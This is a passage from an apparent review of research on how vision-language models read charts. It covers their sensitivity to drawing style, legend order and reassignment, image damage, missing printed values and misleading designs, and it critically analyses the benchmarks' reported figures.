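Resampling barely changed accuracy, while redrawing raised it by 5.5 to 6.1 points over a single answer. A likely reason is that a misreading caused by one particular drawing recurs whenever the model reads that drawing but may not occur with another. Redrawing helps only with more than two versions. With two, accuracy was lower than with one (62.2% against 64.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B), because the median of two numbers is their average, so one wrong reading can make the result wrong even if the other is right.

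Agreement across drawings was also better than agreement across repeated answers at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher agreement than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Agreement across drawings scored 0.102 higher on average, and at least 0.061 higher on every model. On two of the three models, it also scored higher than the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, and on the third the two tied.

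Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. Khanbayov and Kurban counted a dataset as correct if the model was right on more than half of its eight drawings. If no answer was given on more than half, the dataset almost always counted as incorrect, even when the most common answer was right. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 185 of the 1,050 datasets had agreement of 50% or less, and only two of those counted as correct. Low agreement therefore predicts failure partly by definition, unlike the signals that come from a single drawing.

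In an earlier version of the experiment, a software fault stopped Plotly from exporting images, so the program drew every chart with Matplotlib. In those runs, agreement across drawings predicted correctness less well than resampling did, by 0.054. It became the better predictor only after the researchers fixed the fault and both libraries were in use. Combining several drawings improved accuracy in both versions. Varying the style within one library therefore seems enough to cancel out some misreadings, but not to make agreement a better predictor of correctness than resampling.

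An ordinary user can't use this method to check a chart found in a document, because redrawing the chart exactly requires its data, and anyone who has the data can compute the answer without a VLM. The method is more useful for measuring how a model behaves.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

Khanbayov and Kurban tried training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its majority answer every time, which might make sense if most drawings lead to the correct answer. For each of 250 datasets, they took the most common of the model's eight answers, treated it as correct without checking it, and trained a small set of added weights to reproduce it. They trained on bars, grouped bars, stacked bars, lines and scatterplots, and kept 100 datasets with pies and logarithmic axes for testing.

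The accuracy of the aggregated answer fell in all five runs of the experiment, by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the chart types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on new ones. Accuracy from a single drawing also fell in all five runs on the new chart types, by 8.4 to 18.8 points. On the types used in training, it fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in two. Agreement on the new chart types rose, so the model became more consistent but less accurate on them.

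Their explanation follows from the theory of agreement. The training rewards the model for concentrating its answers, whether or not the majority answer is right. Where the majority was wrong, as it often was for scatterplots, the model learned to give the wrong answer more consistently. This also concentrates the errors, which lowers L and removes the condition under which agreement would certify an answer.

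That explains why existing mistakes became more consistent, but not the whole loss of accuracy. By the same theory, training that only strengthened existing majorities would not change the majority answers or their accuracy. Since that accuracy fell by as much as 27.2 points, the training must also have changed which answer was most common. Fine-tuning on a small set of synthetic charts could have damaged the model more generally. Training a second copy on the correct answers and comparing the two would show how much of the loss came from the majority labels.

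The result contrasts with published gains from a similar method. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, made altered copies of each image and question, combined the model's predictions across the copies, and trained the model on the combined answer. The average score of SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small open-weight model, rose from 43.8 to 50.3 across nine benchmarks. These include ChartQA, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 76.7%, although Khanbayov and Kurban describe the gains as a result on natural images.

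The two results conflict less than the averages suggest. More than nine-tenths of SmolVLM2's total gain came from three benchmarks on which it had scored below 10. On ChartQA, combining the predictions without any training gave 76.1%, and training added only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. After training, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than at the start on OCRBench and 2.7 points lower on TextVQA, both of which require reading text in images.

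The procedures also differ. Kaya and colleagues restored the model's original weights before each new question, so a mistake learned on one question could not affect the next. Khanbayov and Kurban trained the model once and then tested it on other charts, so any damage would remain. Their experiment covers one model and one training setup, and the size of the loss varied widely between runs. It shows that training on unverified majority answers can do harm, but not how often. Methods such as Chart-RL do not rely on the majority being right, because they reward a model for matching a known correct answer.

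### Do newer models still depend on style?

All of RENDEQ's results come from synthetic charts and from models released in 2024 and early 2025, two of them from the same family. The program can also redraw tables from a public benchmark, but the researchers have not tested models on those charts. The other experiments with redrawn charts rely heavily on GPT-4o, which was less accurate than GPT-5 on every set of chart questions in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025). The more accurate a model is, the less its answers can vary with style, since a model that is always right gives the same answer in every style.

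*ChartDiff* (Ye, 2026) tested 2026 models by asking them to summarise the differences between two charts. GPT-5.4 did almost equally well whichever library had drawn the charts, with average scores of 4.94 for Matplotlib, 4.97 for Plotly and 4.93 for Plotnine. The scores of the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B varied slightly more, from 4.44 to 4.63. When GPT-5.4 received only a table that DePlot, an older chart-reading model, had extracted from each chart, its score fell to 4.08 for Matplotlib and 3.12 for Plotly. GPT-5.4 wrote the summaries in both cases, so the sensitivity to the library probably arose when DePlot read the chart.

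This result is encouraging for GPT-5.4, but the comparison is not a strict invariance test. Each library drew different data, so Ye could compare only average scores, not individual answers. GPT-5.4 also graded the summaries, including its own, although its grades had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings on a sample of 300. Its own summaries also scored so near the top of the scale that any difference between libraries would be hard to detect.

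*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) is closer in design, since it tests recent Gemini models on the same problems drawn in five styles. However, its tasks involve counting structures in grids and in graphs made of nodes and links, rather than reading values from an axis. Some of the models' errors moved when the researchers transposed the image, so layout can still affect what a 2026 model gets wrong, at least on these diagrams.

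## What happens when categories or legend entries are reordered or reassigned?

Moving a chart's labels, unlike changing its font or palette, tests whether a model uses a label's position in place of its meaning. Designers often order a line chart's legend to match the right-hand ends of the lines, so that the top entry names the top line. This helps people look up a line quickly, but it also lets a model answer "which series finishes highest?" by naming the first legend entry, without matching colours to lines.

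Suppose a chart's red line finishes at 60, its blue line at 40 and its green line at 20, and the legend names them Ash, Birch and Cedar, in that order. Listing the entries as Cedar, Ash, Birch is a reordering. Red still means Ash, and Ash still finishes at 60, so the answer to any question about the data stays the same. Swapping the names Ash and Birch in the legend without changing the lines is a reassignment. Ash is now the blue line, so the correct answer to "where does Ash finish?" changes from 60 to 40. The answers to "where does Cedar finish?" and "where does the red line finish?" stay the same.

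When Bansal and colleagues asked models to locate the legend, Phi-3.5 tended to answer "upper left" and three other open-weight models tended to answer "upper right", wherever the legend was. GPT-4o showed the least bias.

### Editing only the legend

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LegendBench*, built a benchmark around edits of this kind. They use "legend" broadly, for a box of entries, for names written beside the lines or bars, and for the colour bar of a heatmap. Their program stores each test item as a base unit

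b = (s, l, q, y).

Here s is the chart without its legend, including the data and the chart type. The legend specification l records which name each colour, marker, line style or texture stands for, and how the legend appears on the page. The question is q and the correct answer is y. The program stores these parts separately, so it can change l, keep the data fixed, and update q and y as needed. A base unit and its edited versions form a matched group. The released collection has 26,689 items made from 900 base charts.

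The questions fall into four families, which roughly follow the steps a reader takes:

- Parsing questions ask what the legend itself shows, such as which colour stands for "Grade 3".
- Grounding questions require finding the marks that an entry refers to, and often reading a value from them.
- Reasoning questions require a comparison or a calculation that depends on the earlier steps.
- Abstention questions hide some or all of the legend, and the model should decline to answer if what remains is not enough.

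Five of the edits preserve the mapping between names and marks. They shuffle the legend's entries, move or shrink the legend, add highlighting, or print values on the chart. Two edits alter the mapping, by swapping the entries' assignments or by giving series similar colours. Altering the mapping can make the original question refer to the wrong series. If a question asks for the highest value of the red line and that series changes to blue, the program rewrites the question to ask about the blue line.

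Zhang and colleagues compare each model's answers on the original and edited charts. Consistency is the share of mapping-preserving pairs on which the model gives the same correct answer. Responsiveness is the share of mapping-altering pairs on which it moves to the new correct answer. These are the results, in per cent, with general-purpose models first and the four chart-specialised models last:

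| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Consistency | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.8 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.8 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 64.6 | 59.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.2 | 61.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 47.9 | 46.0 |
| LLaVA-HR | 5.8 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| ChartInstruct | 15.2 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
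| TinyChart | 13.8 | 10.1 | 2.2 |
| ChartLlama | 12.3 | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| ChartMLLM | 9.1 | 80.7 | 15.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are considerably more consistent than responsive, but among general-purpose models the gap comes mostly from GPT-4.1-mini, which scored about twice as high on consistency, and GLM-4.6V. Excluding LLaVA-HR, which answered almost nothing correctly, the general-purpose models were on average 7.3 points more consistent than responsive. Without GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.6V as well, the average gap falls to 0.7 points. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-2.5-Flash did slightly better when the mapping changed.

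The result for GPT-4.1-mini is still a good reason to test both. Its overall accuracy was within two points of Qwen3-32B's, but its responsiveness was 25 points lower, a difference that an ordinary benchmark score would not have shown.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of edits. Printing values on a chart makes it easier to read, which helps consistency. Giving two series similar colours lowers responsiveness because it makes the chart harder to read, even for a reader who follows the legend faithfully. Stale predictions and noisy updates both lower the responsiveness score, so a low score does not establish that a model kept its old answer.

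Three of the chart-specialised models show the clearest contrast, although they were seldom right. ChartInstruct answered 15.2% of questions correctly and was consistent on 14.5% of the mapping-preserving pairs, but it was responsive on only 1.8% of the others, so it rarely adapted a correct answer to a new legend. ChartMLLM's consistency was 80.7%, but it answered only 9.1% of questions correctly, so the consistency figure can't be a share of correct answers. It probably counts any repeated answer, right or wrong, in which case ChartMLLM mostly gave the same wrong answer twice.

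### Reading the legend and using it

Most of the general-purpose models were better at reading a legend than at using it. Qwen3-8B answered 75.5% of the legend-reading questions correctly, but matched entries to marks only 52.9% of the time and recovered the right value 43.6% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash matched entries to marks fairly well (75.2%) and struggled mainly with recovering values (47.6%). GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell much less, from 91.1% for reading the legend to 84.4% for matching and 78.3% for values.

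Zhang and colleagues also grouped related questions into chains. A typical chain starts with questions about what the legend shows for one series, which marks belong to that series and what value they have, and ends with a question that depends on all three. The model answers each question separately, and the chain counts as correct only if every answer is correct. GPT-5.6-sol got 83.8% of single questions right, but 52.4% of chains. The researchers take such gaps as a sign that correct final answers can hide failures at earlier steps.

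The gap alone is weak evidence for that. If a model answered 83.8% of questions correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every question right in 59% of three-question chains and 49% of four-question chains. The observed 52.4% lies between the two. A better measure would be the share of correct final answers that followed a wrong answer in the same chain.

The chains reveal more about where reasoning errors begin. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 53.7% of all reasoning questions correctly, but 79.5% of those where it had got every earlier step right. Many of its reasoning errors therefore probably began as misreadings, though charts where a model gets the early steps right may also be easier in other ways.

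### Copying the order of the legend

To test whether models use a legend entry's position as a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues rotated the entries. A chart with N series gets N versions, so that each name appears once in every position. The lines, colours and questions stay the same. With the three lines described earlier, a model asked for Ash's rank should always say "first", while a model that copies the legend's order will change its answer each time:

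| Legend, from top to bottom | Ash's true rank | Answer copied from the legend |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch, Cedar | First | First |
| Cedar, Ash, Birch | First | **Second** |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | First | **Third** |

(Wrong answers in bold.)

Qwen3.5-27B was right 58% of the time when a name's place in the legend matched its rank in the chart. When the two conflicted, it gave the name's place in the legend more often (36%) than the correct rank (30%).

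Some of those answers may be lucky or unlucky guesses. A simple model can separate them out. Suppose that Qwen3.5-27B reads the rank from the chart in a share r of cases, copies the legend's order in a share c, and otherwise guesses, hitting any given rank with overall probability e. Then

- when position and rank match, it is right with probability r + c + e = 0.58
- when they conflict, it is right with probability r + e = 0.30
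- when they conflict, it gives the legend position with probability c + e = 0.36.

Solving these gives c = 0.28 and r = 0.22, which leaves half of the answers as guesses. The model's real behaviour is surely more complicated, but on this estimate it copied the legend somewhat more often than it read the chart. There is also direct evidence of copying, since for 16% of the names the model's answer followed the legend through every rotation, which guessing would seldom produce.

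This model would have scored 58% on a benchmark whose legends all match the order of the lines, nearly twice its score when the orders didn't match. The overall consistency score doesn't reveal the problem either, because shuffling the legend entries is only one of the five edits it covers and most of the questions aren't about rank.

### Textures and missing entries

The way a chart distinguishes its series also affects whether a model can use the legend. Zhang and colleagues drew the same data with different visual cues and again tested Qwen3.5-27B. On bar, pie and area charts, its grounding accuracy was 80% when colour identified the series and 50% when texture, such as dots or hatching, did. The model could usually read the texture in the legend (83% on parsing) but often failed to find it in the chart. Grounding accuracy was 72% with both cues, so adding texture to colour did not help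 and may have hurt.

On scatterplots, colour and markers each scored 83%, and the two combined scored 92%. On line and radar charts, colour scored 86%, markers 80% and line styles 76%. Small differences among these figures could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop for texture is probably too large.

Writing each series' name next to its line makes a separate legend unnecessary. In the RobustCQA experiment, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made this change to charts with several series. On questions that ask for a single reading, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 67% with the default chart to 59%, while GPT-4o's rose from 43% to 48%. With 100 questions each, either change could be noise. Looking up the legend was therefore probably not the main obstacle for these older models, which had more trouble judging heights without printed values.

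Hiding the legend tests whether a model notices that it cannot look something up. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol declined 95% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-4.1-mini declined 4% and the chart-specialised models none. Qwen3.5-27B declined 77%, but it did far worse in a separate experiment that varied which entries were visible:

| What remains of the legend | Unanswerable questions it declined | Refusals that were justified |
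|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 94% |
| Only an unrelated entry | 11% | 98% |
| Only the entry in question | 2% | 33% |
| Everything except that entry | 2% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to partial legends, which leave enough evidence that models guess instead of declining. That can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because the model declined only 18% of unanswerable questions even when the legend was missing entirely. Its 77% on the main benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on other charts with missing legends.

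In the last row of the table, the legend is missing a single entry, which a reader can often work out by elimination because only one name and one colour are left over. The answer key therefore keeps the original answer wherever the visible entries are sufficient. Only 5% of the model's refusals in this condition were on questions that could not be answered from the visible entries.

### Training on the weakest steps

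Knowing which step fails might help in choosing what to train on. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, whose weakest points were matching entries to marks and recovering values. They trained one copy on randomly chosen LegendBench items and another mostly on items that exercise those two steps, with the same amount of training. The scores below are percentages, and all but the last row come from LegendBench items kept out of training:

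| | Before training | Random items | Items for weak steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Whole chains | 14.2 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Matching entries to marks | 52.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Recovering values | 43.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| ChartQA | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Targeted training worked best on the two skills it targeted, matching and recovering values. Matching improved by 16 points, but the advantage over random training in recovering values was under 2 points. Random training did better on reasoning.

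The trained model gains half a point on ChartQA, which Zhang and colleagues read as evidence that the improvement carries over to other charts. But a score near 84% on about 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the result is better described as no detectable loss. The published comparison also measures only accuracy, not responsiveness, so it doesn't show whether the trained model adapts better when a legend changes or has only become better at reading the kinds of chart this generator draws.

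### Names on the axis

A category axis also maps names to marks, but by position rather than colour. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) tested this mapping in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, using 500 synthetic bar charts with one to three series and four to six categories. The names were invented words such as "Gaz" and "Moc", so the models could not have learned anything about them. They asked two open-weight models a total of 5,932 questions, covering the exact value of every bar. They then swapped two names on the axis without changing the bars, which changed the correct answer to any question that included one of those names.

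Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right both before and after the exchange in 95.5% of cases, and InternVL3.5-8B in 95.1%. Exchanging two series in the legend gave almost the same results, 95.2% and 95.0%. Both models answered about 97.5% of the original questions correctly. If their errors before and after were independent, they would be right both times in about 95% of cases, so the exchange seems not to have made the questions harder.

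Swapping two names that were not in the question also had little effect. In Niu and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For legends, this figure is slightly too favourable because 2,494 of the 5,932 questions were about charts that had too few series for such a swap and so were left unchanged. Among the 3,438 questions where the legend did change, the rate was about 0.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.0% for InternVL3.5-8B.

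These scores are far above the 46% responsiveness of the similarly sized Qwen3-8B on LegendBench, but both the models and the charts differ. Niu and colleagues used clean vertical bars in distinct colours, a fixed layout, and questions that needed only one reading. LegendBench includes textures, similar colours, several chart types and calculations. Small models can evidently follow a changed label when the chart is simple, so their failures on LegendBench don't reflect a general inability.

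There is less evidence on axis order than on legends. Niu and colleagues moved the names and left the bars in place, which tests reassignment. A test of order would instead reorder the bars, keeping each with its name, and repeat the question. A model that assumed the leftmost bar was the largest would do well when the bars were sorted from tallest to shortest and badly when the same bars were sorted by name.

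The closest studies treat unusual ordering as a form of misleading design. Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, gave four 2024 models a test, designed for people, that uses misleading charts. On charts whose scales ran in an inappropriate order, no model answered more than 18% of the questions correctly. The test does not pair these charts with properly ordered versions, so the low scores could be due as much to the questions as to the order. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) includes only nine items with shuffled axis labels or legends, so one answer changes the score by 11 percentage points.

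Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found them poor at spotting misleading features, including manipulated order. But a model could fail to spot a manipulated order and still give the same answer when the order changes, or the reverse.

A test that re-sorts bars also needs a question with one correct answer. *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages* (2023) started from the hypothesis that people notice the largest values first when bars descend from left to right, and the smallest first when they ascend. If a model's summary shifts in the same way after sorting, the model may only be emphasizing what the new order makes prominent, whereas naming a different bar as the largest is an error.

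## How much do damaged images and misleading designs hurt?

Changing a chart's font or legend order leaves the chart readable. Damaging the image or using a misleading design also leaves the data unchanged, but makes the chart harder to read. The damage might be blur from an out-of-focus camera or a stain that covers part of the page. A misleading design suggests a wrong conclusion, for example by starting an axis at 90 instead of zero.

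An invariance test assumes that the correct answer stays the same after the change, but damage can make that answer impossible to determine. In the three-bar chart of Ash, Birch and Cedar, Birch is still visibly the tallest after a slight blur. A stain over the tops of Birch and Cedar hides which of them is taller, so a careful reader would decline to answer. If the answer key still lists "Birch", that reader is marked wrong, while anyone who guesses Birch gets full credit.

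### Is the answer still in the image?

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, set the severity of the damage by what people could read. They damaged ChartQA charts in ten ways, including blur, speckles, faded colours, shadows and shifts that push part of the chart out of the frame. For each kind of damage, 42 people started with the worst of ten levels and moved to milder ones until they judged the chart readable, then answered a question about it. Their answers determined three levels:

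- Easy is the worst level at which at least 90% of the participants could read the chart correctly.
- Medium is the level at which the largest number of participants succeeded.
- Hard is the worst level at which at least one participant succeeded.

Most people could not read the charts at the hard level, so a model's failure there is weak evidence of a fault. ChartMoE, a chart-specialised model, scored 19% with speckles at that level and 16% with a completely black image, so the speckles left it almost nothing to read.

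The levels also depend on the charts participants happened to see. The question for faded colours required tracing one of two overlapping lines, and 75% of participants got it wrong. But only 2% of ChartQA's questions depend on colour. DocOwl1.5, a document-reading model, scored about 70% on both undamaged charts and charts with hard fading, but only 17% on charts with hard speckles.

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 kinds of image damage in a pilot study. They excluded pixelation, which reduced six models' accuracy by 46% on average, because it made the characters unrecognisable. From the rest they chose five kinds, partly based on how much each lowered accuracy and how well it distinguished between the models. They left out fog, frost and low contrast, which each reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Their results therefore describe unusually harmful damage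 rather than a typical sample.

### What mild and severe damage cost

These are some of the CHAOS results, in per cent, averaged over the ten kinds of image damage. The last four models are chart-specialised.

| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 85.1 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
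| Janus-Pro-7B | 60.0 | 50.3 | 38.9 | 25.6 |
| ChartMoE | 84.5 | 78.5 | 63.4 | 38.9 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 24.9 |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 16.6 |

Moured and colleagues report that even easy damage, which people hardly notice, lowers performance by at least 4%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. They also conclude that chart-specialised models are the least robust. That conclusion relies on ChartAssistant and ChartInstruct, which seem to lose about 30 points to easy damage, measured from scores of 80% and 67% on undamaged charts. The paper's detailed results put those undamaged scores at an average of 57% and 13% instead. Measured from 57%, ChartAssistant loses about 8 points. ChartInstruct's 13% is lower than its scores on most damaged charts, so neither 67% nor 13% can be trusted as its baseline.

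The robustness score that the researchers propose has a problem of its own. If A is a model's accuracy on undamaged charts and Aₓ its accuracy at severity x, the score is the average over the three levels of

1 − (1 − Aₓ) / ((Aₓ / A)² + 1 / A).

The formula is meant to combine the accuracy that remains with the share of the original accuracy that the model kept. Moured and colleagues describe a score of 1 as no loss and 0 as complete failure, which is true only for a model that makes no mistakes on undamaged charts. A model with A = 0.8 scores 0.91 if it loses no accuracy and 0.20 if it loses all of it. A model with A = 0.4 that loses all its accuracy scores 0.60, which is more than ChartInstruct's 0.565. The accuracies themselves are a better guide than the score, which is almost the same for TinyChart and Janus-Pro (0.698) even though TinyChart was more accurate at every level and kept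 a larger share of its accuracy on average.

CHAOS also garbles the wording of the questions in five ways, four of them typing errors. The fifth, replacing words with similar ones, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy the most. On questions written by people, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 52.0% with hard word replacement, and to 72.3% with stray characters inserted. But a similar word may change the question's meaning, in which case a changed answer is not an error.

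Newer models seem to withstand ordinary damage well. *LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on questions about sets of charts, before and after six kinds of change. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the most accurate model, lost at most 1.4 points to blur, compression, visual noise or watermarks. It lost 2.1 points when misleading text appeared in the background ("data noise") and 2.8 points when an image-generating model redrew the charts in another style, such as a whiteboard sketch.

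Xiao and colleagues single out data noise and redrawing as the serious threats. This is too strong for the leading model, which answered 6 and 8 fewer questions correctly, out of about 287 in each condition. Results from other models support the claim more. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite lost 5.9 points to redrawing, and GPT-5.4 nano lost 20.6 points to the misleading text but nothing to blur. The redrawing result needs some caution because an image-generating model can shift a bar or change a number, although the researchers intended the answers to stay the same.

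These figures are for models that saw every chart in a set. When they saw only the charts they needed, most models did better after the damage, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro gained between 17 and 21 points in every condition. The comparison may have used the wrong baseline, because blur cannot add information to a chart and the gain is close to the 18-point gap between this model's scores on the benchmark's robustness questions (88.6%) and main questions (70.6%).

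### Are charts more fragile than documents?

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems on 812 questions, damaging the images in five ways at three strengths each. They divided each system's lowest accuracy across the 15 conditions by its accuracy on undamaged images. This worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on documents, receipts, street signs and similar images, and 0.676 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

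The difference is much smaller when averaged over all 15 conditions. The systems kept about 94% of their accuracy on the first group and 91% on the second, so most of the damage hurt charts and diagrams only slightly more than it hurt documents. The large gap in the worst case comes from a few conditions. One of the main ones is a colour shift, which slides the red, green and blue layers of the image apart by three to five pixels. At the strongest shift, several models lost more than 40% of their accuracy on the second group. Only 150 of that group's 330 questions are about charts, and the pooled scores do not show whether accuracy fell most on charts, tables or geometry diagrams.

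High accuracy on undamaged images did not guarantee high accuracy in the worst case. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly answered 78% of the questions about charts, tables and geometry when the images were undamaged, compared with 72% for Gemini 3 Flash. In their worst conditions, Qwen scored about 49% and Gemini about 62%.

### Misreading or declining?

A lower score can mean that a model misread the damaged chart or that it declined to read it. Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *LOSING THE PLOT*, counted how often models asked for clarification or complained about the image. They wrote 100 exam-style questions, each on a different chart, in which the model has to pick the false statement about the chart from several options. The table gives the number of correct answers under heavy damage, with the number of complaints in brackets.

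| Damage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |

If complaints count as wrong answers, as the scoring rule implies, GPT-4o was right on 54 of the 80 defocused charts it answered, or 67.5%. That is close to its 70% on clean charts, so its drop may come mostly from justified complaints. Gemini was right on 50 of 89, or 56%, far below its usual 88%, so it must have misread many of the charts. The comparison is rough, because the charts a model answers may be the easier ones. Claude's and Gemini's published results for three other kinds of heavy damage are identical, including the number of complaints, so some of those entries may be copying errors.

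Models rarely mentioned any problem except blur. Shin and colleagues also covered up to 7% of each chart, either at random or over the text and the regions that an image model's attention marked as important. The targeted patches lowered the three models' accuracy by 10 to 12 points and the random ones by 1 to 8, and the models often failed to mention that anything was missing. This drop is hard to interpret, since a patch over an axis label or a legend may hide the answer. Oamen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring recoverable and unrecoverable elements separately.

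### Removing the printed values

Deleting the numerals printed on a chart also takes away evidence, although the bars, lines and axes stay intact.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ChartR*, compared this change with ordinary damage. They made four versions of each of 200 charts, one blurred, one noisy, one watermarked and one without its numeric labels. They also broke each question into 4 to 10 sub-questions, such as what the values are, which is highest and how far apart two of them are. Across twelve models they found sharp drops under these changes and identified reading values as the main bottleneck. The results for four further models show which change matters most (per cent correct on the final question):

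| Model | Original | Noise | Blur | Watermark | No printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |

The blur and noise were mild, and with 200 questions most of the differences in those columns could be due to chance. Removing the printed values cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by half. GPT-5 mini still answered 86% of the same questions correctly from the bars, lines and axes, with the usual 5% margin for numbers, so missing information cannot explain most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash had been reading the printed values and was poor at reading the bars and lines, like GPT-4o in the redrawing experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues.

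The contrast is greater when the sub-questions are also counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the final question and every sub-question correctly for 75% of the original charts and 20% of those without printed values. GPT-5 mini fell from 81% to 70%.

### A truncated axis in numbers

A misleading design usually keeps all the evidence, but its shapes suggest a different answer from the numbers. Suppose a chart has two bars, Ash at 92 and Birch at 100, with the values printed above them. If the axis starts at b instead of zero, the drawn heights are 92 − b and 100 − b.

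| Axis starts at | Drawn height of Ash | Drawn height of Birch | Birch's height divided by Ash's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 100 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 42 | 50 | 1.19 |
| 80 | 12 | 20 | 1.67 |
| 90 | 2 | 10 | 5.00 |

A reader asked how many times as large Birch is can divide the printed values and get 1.09, wherever the axis starts. Comparing the lengths of the bars instead gives 5 when the axis starts at 90. Without the printed values, a reader could still find the right answer by checking the top of each bar against the scale. A model that answers 1.09 may therefore have understood the axis or just read the two labels, and deleting the labels would help distinguish the two.

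The effect of a misleading design also depends on the question asked. Truncating the axis never changes which bar is taller, so "which is largest?" is a poor test of whether truncation misleads a model. Inverting the axis reverses the apparent order. On a line chart, a series that grows from 40 to 60 then slopes downward, and a reader who ignores the scale will report a decline.

### Which designs mislead models?

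In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight misleading designs. Both charts in a pair show the same data, taken from ChartQA's tables, but only one has the misleading design. In a shorter study, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), the researchers had divided such designs into those that manipulate an axis and those that draw the data in an unsuitable form.

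The models answered the same question about both charts on a seven-point scale. For a trend, the options run from a strong decrease (1) through no clear trend (4) to a strong increase (7). A program works out the correct option from the data. The published measure is not a loss of accuracy but a Deception Score, the average over all pairs of

|answer on misleading chart − correct| − |answer on faithful chart − correct|.

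If the correct option is 3 and a model answers 4 on the faithful chart and 6 on the misleading one, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart keeps a model's ordinary mistakes from counting as deception. These are the scores of four of the ten models:

| Misleading design | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 0.18 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
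| Unsuitable chart type, such as a line joining unrelated categories | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.58 | −0.17 |
| Bubbles whose size exaggerates the data | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.26 |
| Map colours that are too similar or out of order | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Two vertical axes with different scales | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pie or ring drawn in 3D | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
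| Stretched or flattened chart | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The inverted axis accounts for about half of GPT-4o's total. Reading a moderate increase as a moderate decrease is an error of four steps, so a model that reversed half of such trends and read the rest correctly would score near 2. Most of the other designs moved the answers by less than one step on average. Truncated axes barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

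A low score does not necessarily mean that a model reads charts well. The small Qwen3-VL-2B has a lower average than GPT-4o, but on truncated and dual axes it apparently gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. As in any invariance test, a model that never changes its answer scores well, so interpreting the score also requires the model's accuracy on the faithful charts.

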